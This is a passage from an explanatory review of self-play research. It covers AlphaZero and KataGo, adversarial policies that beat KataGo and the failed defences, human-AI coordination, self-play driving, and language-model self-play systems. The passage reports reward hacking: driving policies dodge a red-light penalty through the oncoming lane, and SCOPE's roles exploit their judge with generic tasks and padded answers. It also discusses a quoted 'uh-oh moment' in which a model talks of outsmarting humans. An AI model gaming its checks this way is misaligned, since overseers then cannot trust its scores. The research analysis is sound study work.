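Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. This would make the average gain less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times.

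A bigger weakness is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games as a control, although the researchers did compare the AI student with one trained on random positions. The four grandmasters may have learned only to look for the kind of counterintuitive move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to such priming. They fairly call the result a proof of concept. It shows that world-class players can sometimes learn to predict moves they had missed, but not that they learned these 13 concepts in particular.

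### Copying and understanding

Players might have copied the programs' moves without understanding them. Copying does seem to happen, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program far more often since 2017. Because Shin and colleagues scored quality with KataGo, a player who simply memorised the moves KataGo rates highest would get an excellent score.

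Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorizing AI moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's best choice, and the quality of these moves also rose. Replies played just after an opponent had left KataGo's recommended sequence, when a memorized line would no longer help, improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, yet quality also rose in moves 21 to 50. Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game.

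These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying as the full explanation. A player could still have memorized a program's second choice, or a general habit such as invading corners early. Pure copying would show that people had not understood the moves, but if professionals had to copy good moves from a program, those moves were probably still new to them.

### Novelty in a closed game

A more serious objection is that Go and chess are closed problems. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* describes Go as a confined problem with rules and a clear end, whereas people also deal with problems that have neither. On this view, a new corner sequence in Go is weak evidence that self-play could produce a new idea in medicine or politics.

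Even a closed game can be a hard place to find new ideas. Professional Go players had made little measurable progress for 66 years, although they knew the rules perfectly and had strong incentives to improve. If so much remained to be found in Go, people have probably missed good ideas in less thoroughly studied fields too.

That reply addresses how much is left to discover, but not whether self-play could discover it. Antonoglou himself called games a limited test bed because the real world is messy and unbounded. He pointed out that MuZero had since helped compress YouTube videos, but that work reused a training method rather than a strategy learned in a game. A strange idea for treating a disease would also need a clinical trial, because there is no fast simulator to test it in.

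## How far skills from self-play carry beyond the training game

Self-play found good new moves in Go, chess and backgammon, the same games the programs had trained on. It can lead to general intelligence only if the skills it produces still work in conditions that training did not include, such as an opponent with strange habits, a human partner instead of a copy of the agent, or a new task. Agents that excel at their training game have often failed in such conditions, though there are exceptions.

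### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to score professional moves, learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To give the adversary a chance of winning, the researchers started it on early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

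Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, so the game ended while those stones still kept the territory from counting. People would normally agree to remove such stones as dead, but the computer scoring rules that KataGo uses count them, so the win is close to a technicality. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

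They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, which won by capturing stones. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

The table shows how the second adversary did against the ordinary KataGo. A visit is one simulation in the tree search, so more visits mean more calculation before each move. The adversary always used 600 visits.

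| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra calculation helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, which is too slow to rely on as a defence.

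Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes one of the strongest Go players in existence. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rare in real games as skill rises.

People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine understood the idea behind the method well enough to apply it to Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and beat it too. The adversary, which had trained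 only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

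Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They did this because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that such a network might fail to follow a ring across a large area.

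All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
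| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small centre | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up capturing one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule and receives a direct signal showing which moves the rule forbids.

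After the nine rounds, KataGo beat the attackers it had already met in almost every game, provided it could search a little. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack takes little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too. Finding enough attacks is difficult, because the attacking side in their experiment used 18 times as much computing as the defending side.

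### Why self-play leaves such gaps

A self-play program practises only on positions that its own play reaches. If neither side ever tries to trap a ring, misjudging rings never loses a game, so training doesn't correct the error. Tesauro had feared this kind of gap in self-taught programs for games without dice.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play too, since playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration. They reached this view by elimination, after the vision transformer proved as vulnerable as the older type of network, and they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the project, mentions the nature of Go as another possible cause.

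But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. KataGo has practised on many ring positions since late 2022, and it still loses to variants that look no harder to a person. It learned to handle the examples without learning what they have in common, whereas a human novice can learn to avoid the trick from a short explanation.

In theory, ideal self-play in a game like Go ends in an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo is evidently far from one. Both teams suggest training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, but neither tried it on Go.

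### Partners with private habits

An unexpected mistake by the other player usually helps an agent in a competitive game, but can hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two tiny games. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best reply chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to choose well and aims for 8 points, but if the partner errs, it gets 1, the worst possible result.

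Agents that learn together also settle on habits that outsiders don't share. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Some agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. This works well between two agents that learned the same convention, but a human partner would be unlikely to guess it.

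Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained in a population of agents that learned together. A third kind trained with a network that imitated people. The researchers had trained that network on about half of the roughly 16 human games they recorded for each kitchen.

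The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated human. Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with imitations of humans scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and by population training (p < 0.01).

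The failures were easy to see. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well if both cooks go the same way, so self-play does not favour the direction a person would choose.

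The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitated human helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since population training should then have had a similar benefit and did not, but they couldn't rule it out.

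Later research suggests that variety does help if designers choose it well. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak, because the result (p = 0.045) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four agents.

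Training with partners who pursue the same goal in different ways may not prepare an agent for what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with a varied pool of partners, all trained to score well. When a person preferred to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway and produced a worthless mixture.

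### Why Diplomacy agents needed human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all move at the same time, and a player usually needs a neighbour's support to advance, so the value of a move depends on what the others will do. A group of agents can develop a stable understanding of who supports whom, but one of them will still misjudge human players whose expectations differ.

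*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diplomacy agents trained by self-play developed conventions that were consistent among themselves but worked badly with human partners. Researchers then anchored both the training and the search to a model of human play, and the resulting agents coordinated better with people.

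Anchoring adds a penalty for straying from what a person would do. In the form that Cornelisse and colleagues use for driving, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_o\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the agent's probability for each action when it observes $o$, and $\tau$ gives the probabilities from a network that imitates people. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

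Suppose people pass an oncoming cyclist on the right 90% of the time, and an agent is penalised for departing from human behaviour. An agent that does the same as people has no penalty. One that picks sides at random has a penalty of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx0.37$, and one that passes on the left 90% of the time has a penalty of about 1.76. If both sides are equally safe when the agent plays with copies of itself, even a small penalty is enough to make it favour the human habit. But the self-play reward can outweigh the penalty if the human habit is clearly worse for the task.

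### Training on a whole space of games

DeepMind tried to make skills more general by varying the training game. Its XLand project (2021) generated a vast range of games in a simulated 3D world by recombining landscapes, objects, players and goals. After training, its agents could take part in games they had not seen in training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. A later agent, AdA (2023), had 25 billion possible tasks, as Hughes and colleagues describe. It could work out an unfamiliar task by trial and error in a few attempts, without changing its network's weights.

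AdA transferred its skills more widely than the hide-and-seek agents did when OpenAI gave them new building tasks. But people had designed the physics, the objects and the vocabulary of possible goals, and the unfamiliar tasks reused all of these. Much of AdA's progress also came from an automatic curriculum that picked tasks of suitable difficulty. AdA is therefore better evidence for training on varied tasks than for training against rivals.

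### Learning to drive without human drivers

Driving is a harder test because it exists outside the laboratory and people have already settled its conventions. It is also not a zero-sum game, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play are in variants of zero-sum games.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map, from lorries to pedestrians, and one network controls them all. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of that driving was too ordinary to learn from, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments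 when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

Without further training, the same policy beat the best earlier results on three established driving tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Those results came from specialist systems, each trained or designed for one test. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions.

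Gigaflow is the best case so far of self-play carrying over to new surroundings, but only nuPlan and Waymax tested the policy on unfamiliar roads, because its training maps were altered versions of CARLA's. The other cars in those two tests also differed from human drivers. In Waymax they followed the paths of real drivers, but a formula controlled how they reacted to traffic, and in nuPlan they followed the centre of the lane.

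Gigaflow's figure of more than 3 million km between incidents needs the same care, because it comes from simulated traffic in which every driver was the same policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* puts the human rate in the United States at one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, which makes the policy look almost four times as safe. But the simulation tested only how well the policy drives among copies of itself, and the Overcooked agents also did very well when paired with copies of themselves.

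### What the designers of Gigaflow supplied

The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic still covers reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, following the lane's centre and direction, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it. People also supplied eight maps with 136 km of road, the physics of the vehicles, and a way to vary the drivers. Each simulated driver got its own weights for the reward terms, so some were cautious and a few would drive against traffic. No driver could see the others' weights.

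*TerraZero* (2026) criticizes Gigaflow for relying on synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. The first criticism is fair, but the second is harder to accept because Gigaflow's vehicles differed in size, turning and acceleration.

The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as noisy numbers, so it did not have to find them in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play driving research had the same limit, and extends the approach to images.

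An independent attempt to build a similar system shows how much such choices matter. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. On CARLA's main set of test routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This was not an exact replication, because their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less simulated driving experience (57 and 630 years). But several failures had more specific causes than these differences in scale.

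Their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so they left out any penalty for crossing those lines. The policies then often drove past stop signs, which Gigaflow hardly ever did. The red-light penalty applied only to crossing a line in the correct lane. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined, the policy avoided the penalty by entering the junction through the oncoming lane, the same kind of surprise as box surfing.

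The researchers also set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts in which one car had priority and the other faced a give-way line. The cars never collided, but they didn't follow the traffic code's priority rules. In 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, and hiding the lines changed what happened in only one encounter.

### Half an hour of human driving

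*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads. It too anchors training to a human-like model. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data such an anchor needs. Their reward was just +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested each policy among recorded human drivers, who followed their original paths whatever the policy did.

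| Training | Human driving data | Collisions the policy caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut collisions by two thirds, and the policy did better than one that had learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving. The better policy gained nearly all its skill from about 60 years of simulated self-play, and learned from the recordings mostly which of many workable driving styles people use.

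Despite this gain, the anchored policy left the road more often, and the share of trips it completed without any accident stayed at about 97%. Because the recorded drivers could not react, the test shows only whether the policy fits in with what people did, not how they would respond to it.

### When skills carried over

The successful cases had a lot of the right kind of variation in training. Sisask and colleagues made each simulated car respond up to 10% more or less strongly to steering and acceleration commands, and did not give the policy the exact amount. Before they added this, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond in more complicated ways. Gigaflow varied its maps, vehicles and drivers, and its policy could handle new roads and new traffic. KataGo, by contrast, trained on an enormous number of Go positions but only against opponents that played the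 way it did.

For skills to carry over, the new task also had to reward what training had rewarded. About 84% of the red-light violations by Tartu's policies in CARLA came from a difference in rules, which more practice under the training rule could not have fixed. Training allowed a car to cross the line before the light turned red, but CARLA penalized the car if it had not yet fully entered the junction.

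Working with people required something further, either human examples or partners with many different conventions.

Even the most successful agents transferred their skills only to similar tasks. Gigaflow's policy drove in unfamiliar cities, and AdA solved new problems made of familiar parts. In both cases, people had chosen what would vary in training, which largely determined how far the skills could transfer.

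## How language models set and solve their own problems

A language model learns from vast amounts of human text before self-play begins, so it starts with far broader abilities than an agent that has only driven or played Go. But it lacks a game, since no rule determines which of two essays on the French Revolution has won.

The designer therefore needs a verifier to replace the rules. The designer can restrict the model to questions whose answers a computer can check, such as what a program will return, or have it play simple games in text. A model can also judge the answers, which works for almost any question, but the judge's mistakes then affect the training.

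*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that most researchers have stayed with questions that a computer can check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed 1,250 papers and ranked the checks from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the demonstrated self-improvement gets weaker further down the ranking, but this is their reading of a very young literature, not a controlled comparison.

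### A model that writes its own programming puzzles

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one language model both proposes problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns.

Take an invented program that receives a list of whole numbers, drops the even ones and adds up the rest. Given [3, 4, 5], it returns 8. Hiding different parts of this problem gives three kinds of question:

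- *Deduction*: the solver sees the program and the input [3, 4, 5], and has to predict the output.
- *Abduction*: the solver sees the program and the output 8, and has to find an input that produces it. [3, 4, 5] is correct, but so is [1, 7].
- *Induction*: the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program, and has to write a program that does the same. Further examples stay hidden, so a program that merely lists the visible answers will fail.

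Training repeats the following loop:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input that differ from them. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a message.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system throws the problem away if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs.
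3. The system stores each valid problem together with the output from the interpreter.
4. The model tries to solve the new problems.
5. The interpreter checks the answers. For abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its work in both roles.

The proposer never has to know the answer to its own question, because the interpreter works it out. A model can therefore set itself problems that it can't yet solve and still get reliable marks. Abduction benefits most from this, since running a program forwards is easy but working back from an output to an input can be very hard. (The list of forbidden modules includes one with functions designed to be practically impossible to reverse.)

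### How difficult the problems should be

To reward the proposer, the system first has the model attempt each new problem eight times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875. Four successes get 0.5, and seven get 0.125. A problem that the model always or never solves gets nothing. The formula therefore gives the largest reward to the hardest problems that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards problems of moderate difficulty most.

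In practice, the difference is smaller than it looks. The proposer can make a problem harder or easier, but it can't choose how many of the eight attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8 .$$

The first term is the average share of failures. The second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise earn a full point. The result is highest, at about 0.65, when $p$ is roughly 26%. At 50% it is 0.50, and at 1% only 0.07, because all eight attempts at a nearly impossible problem usually fail and earn nothing. The best problems for the proposer are therefore solved less than half the time, but are not extremely hard. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the peak would move to about 6%, so the number of attempts has a large effect on the difficulty of the training.

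The proposer's reward mattered less than one might expect, and less than the variety of the problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only as a solver and prompted it for new problems, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The score fell to 43.8 when the model wrote deduction and abduction problems without seeing earlier examples, and to 43.3 when it practised only deduction.

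### Results in mathematics and coding

The tests were three standard sets of coding problems and six of mathematics problems, none of which look much like the puzzles. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A 7B model has about seven billion weights. The table compares the average scores, in per cent, of versions of the 7B model.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Human-made problems used | Coding | Maths | Overall |
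|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model after self-play | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General model after training on maths and science problems (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Instruct model, Alibaba's own tuned version | Over 1 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Instruct model after training on coding problems (CodeR1) | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
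| Coder model, specialized in programming | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder model after self-play | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Self-play raised the mathematics average by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coder. Models that other teams had trained on human coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Training on the puzzles therefore taught, or at least brought out, something that ordinary programming exercises did not.

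The coder's overall score of 50.4 was the best of any 7B model in the comparison, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two had different starting points. When both methods started from the same general model, training on human problems scored higher than self-play, also by 1.8 points. In mathematics, the best model trained on human problems scored 45.8, well above both self-play models.

Self-play also raised the general model's score almost exactly to that of the instruct model, which Alibaba had tuned itself. That is impressive for a method that used no human-made problems. But puzzles about lists and loops can't have taught the general model geometry, so the result suggests that its low initial score understated the ability it already had.

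Some of the individual scores are also imprecise. Two of the mathematics tests come from AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, and each counts as much towards the average as a test with 500 questions. The coder's rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 competition means it solved six questions instead of two.

Zhao and colleagues also report that bigger models gained more. The coder models' overall scores rose by 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. However, the 14B coder started with a lower mathematics average than the 7B one (20.2 against 23.9), which is odd for a model twice the size and left it more room to improve. The pattern is also weaker for the general models, whose scores, averaged in the same way, rose by about 7 points at 7B and 8 at 14B.

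### What "zero data" leaves in

"Zero data" means no person supplied the training problems or their answers. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but the Absolute Zero Reasoner starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including code and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that was much weaker at code and mathematics, gained only 3.2 points from the same self-play, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that used human mathematics problems.

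People also wrote the interpreter and the prompts. The prompts ask for "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe each problem as an IQ test, and suggest ingredients such as trees, recursion and dynamic programming. This is less help than a set of exercises, but it is a good part of a syllabus. (The system also started with one example program, which returned its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it.)

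The variety of questions a model asks itself depends on the examples it has read. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to write 1,000 questions each without examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of 12. When they used a whole pool of existing instructions as examples, the figure rose to 29.

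Some evidence also suggests that human examples may not help much in the end. Zhao and colleagues started the Absolute Zero Reasoner with problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The model did better on coding tests at first, but it levelled off at about the same score as before, and its mathematics was worse.

Researchers define terms such as "self-improvement" loosely. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a system as self-improving even if it uses outside verifiers or teacher models, provided that the loop runs without people once it has started. The Absolute Zero Reasoner clearly meets that definition, but it is much weaker evidence for "something out of nothing", the phrase in Sutskever's 2017 email.

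### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner produced a strange chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. It described a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function meant to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment", report several like it, and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

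The example shows little about what the model had become. It was apparently writing a problem, and its instructions told it to make the output hard for a "test subject" to predict, so the task was to outsmart the solver. The grand language is common in the fiction and online writing that models learn from. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often such passages occurred, whether Llama wrote them before self-play, or whether they accompanied any harmful behaviour. That information would be needed to show that self-play had given the model a worrying aim.

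Here the model writes its own problems during training and learns from them before anyone has seen them, whereas in ordinary training people can read the problems in advance. That is a reason for oversight even without this one passage.

### Other sources of tasks and checks

Three other systems use alternatives to a code interpreter, which can only check facts about programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write mathematics questions and accepts the answer the model gives most often. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model play text games against itself. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from documents and uses a frozen copy of the model as the judge.

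| System | Source of tasks | Check | Model | Tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Programs the model writes | Running the code | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Six in mathematics | 15.2 |
| R-Zero | Questions the model writes | Agreement among its answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 6.5 |
| R-Zero | The same | The same | Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 7.5 |
| SPIRAL | Three two-player games | Rules of the games | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight in mathematics, science and general knowledge | 10.5 |
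| SCOPE | Wikipedia pages | Frozen copy of the model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Eight in research, planning, advice and writing | 10.4 |

The gains don't rank the methods, because the tests and most of the starting models differ.

### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a *Challenger* that writes questions and a *Solver* that answers them, and trains them in turn. The Challenger gets the most reward when the Solver answers correctly about half the time. The questions come without an answer key, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If the Solver answers 12 in six of ten attempts and 15 in the other four, 12 counts as correct.

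Rewarding agreement among a model's answers works if its mistakes are scattered, because correct attempts then agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, training reinforces it. An even split among the answers may mean that the question is at the edge of what the Solver can do, or that it is so badly worded that it has no single answer.

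Even so, the method produced gains outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that after three rounds, the average general reasoning score had risen by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.7 for the smaller OctoThinker-3B. The 8B Qwen model gained less than the 4B model in the table, which gained 7.5 points, whereas larger models gained more with the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also treats training as a game that a model plays against itself. It reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved at mathematics, coding and following instructions without any additional data.

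### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

SPIRAL avoids the problem of checking answers by returning to games with a clear winner. A single model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple trading game. At each turn it reasons in words and then states its move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game.

One side often has an advantage, such as the first move. If the network got full credit for every win, it would partly be learning from luck in the choice of sides. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the result for each game $G$ and side $p$, and train on the difference:

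$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p},$$

where $R_p$ is the result for that side. If the first player usually averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps of training.

Surprisingly, the models also improved outside the games. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's average to 43.4%. Perfect play in noughts and crosses or Kuhn poker is simple, so the models can't have gained these points by finding ever deeper strategies.

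Liu and colleagues think the models carried habits of reasoning over from games to mathematics. They found examples of the models using case-by-case analysis and expected-value calculations in both. Such transfer is plausible, since poker players and students of probability both have to weigh outcomes by how likely they are. But people picked out these patterns afterwards, and the examples don't show how much of the gain the patterns caused.

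When the researchers trained the 4B model to imitate 25,000 games by a much larger model, it reached 39.7%, so about half of the gain did not require self-play. Practice against fixed opponents did not improve the model as steadily as self-play did, because the model learned to exploit those opponents' particular weaknesses. Self-play therefore seems to have added something beyond exposure to the games.

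Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to answer questions, gained only 2 points, while models without such tuning gained 8 to 10.5. We would also expect this difference if the games mainly taught untuned models to use knowledge they already had. But Liu and colleagues report a benefit for a model that had already learned to reason at length too, so this can't be the entire explanation.

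### Judging answers that have no single solution

SCOPE deals with tasks such as summaries, plans and long explanations. It starts with three copies of a model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia page and writes a task based on it. The Solver doesn't see the page and has to search for the information. The judge, a copy that never changes, reads the page, writes a list of criteria called a *rubric* and marks the answers against it.

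Suppose the page is about a bridge that collapsed, and the task is to explain why. The rubric might require the answer to name the wind as the cause, give the year and describe how engineers changed later designs. An answer that meets two of the three criteria scores 0.67. The judge is no more capable than the Solver was at the start, but it can check the answer against the page.

The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5 and falls to zero when that average is 0 or 1. Kwan and colleagues then train the Solver only on tasks where its average score is between 0.2 and 0.8.

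Both roles found ways to exploit the judge. The Challenger began to write generic tasks unrelated to the page, until the researchers added a relevance check. The Solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher, so the researchers had to penalize length. These exploits resemble box surfing, except that they relied on the judge's preferences instead of faulty physics.

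After three rounds, SCOPE raised average scores on the eight tests for all three models Kwan and colleagues tried. They compared it with training on about 9,000 prompts that people collected.

| Model | Before | After SCOPE | After training on collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

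SCOPE did slightly better for two models and slightly worse for one, a good result for a system that wrote its own tasks. It still relies on human-written text from Wikipedia.

Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave the final scores. It had no part in the training but may share some of the judge's preferences. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric and from 64% to 84% with one. Kwan and colleagues found that their own judge struggled more with writing good rubrics than with applying them.

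Factual questions with short answers give firmer evidence, because grading them depends less on taste. SCOPE never trained the three models on such questions, yet they improved on them by 13.8, 7.8 and 9.2 points. Much of this gain probably comes from better searching, which the Solver had practised on every task.

Training the Challenger was essential in SCOPE. When it was frozen, the Solver stopped improving after the first round. Training the proposer had only a small effect in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, but there the proposer shares its network with the solver, so it changes whenever the solver learns, even without a reward of its own.

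### Agents that search, use tools and repair software

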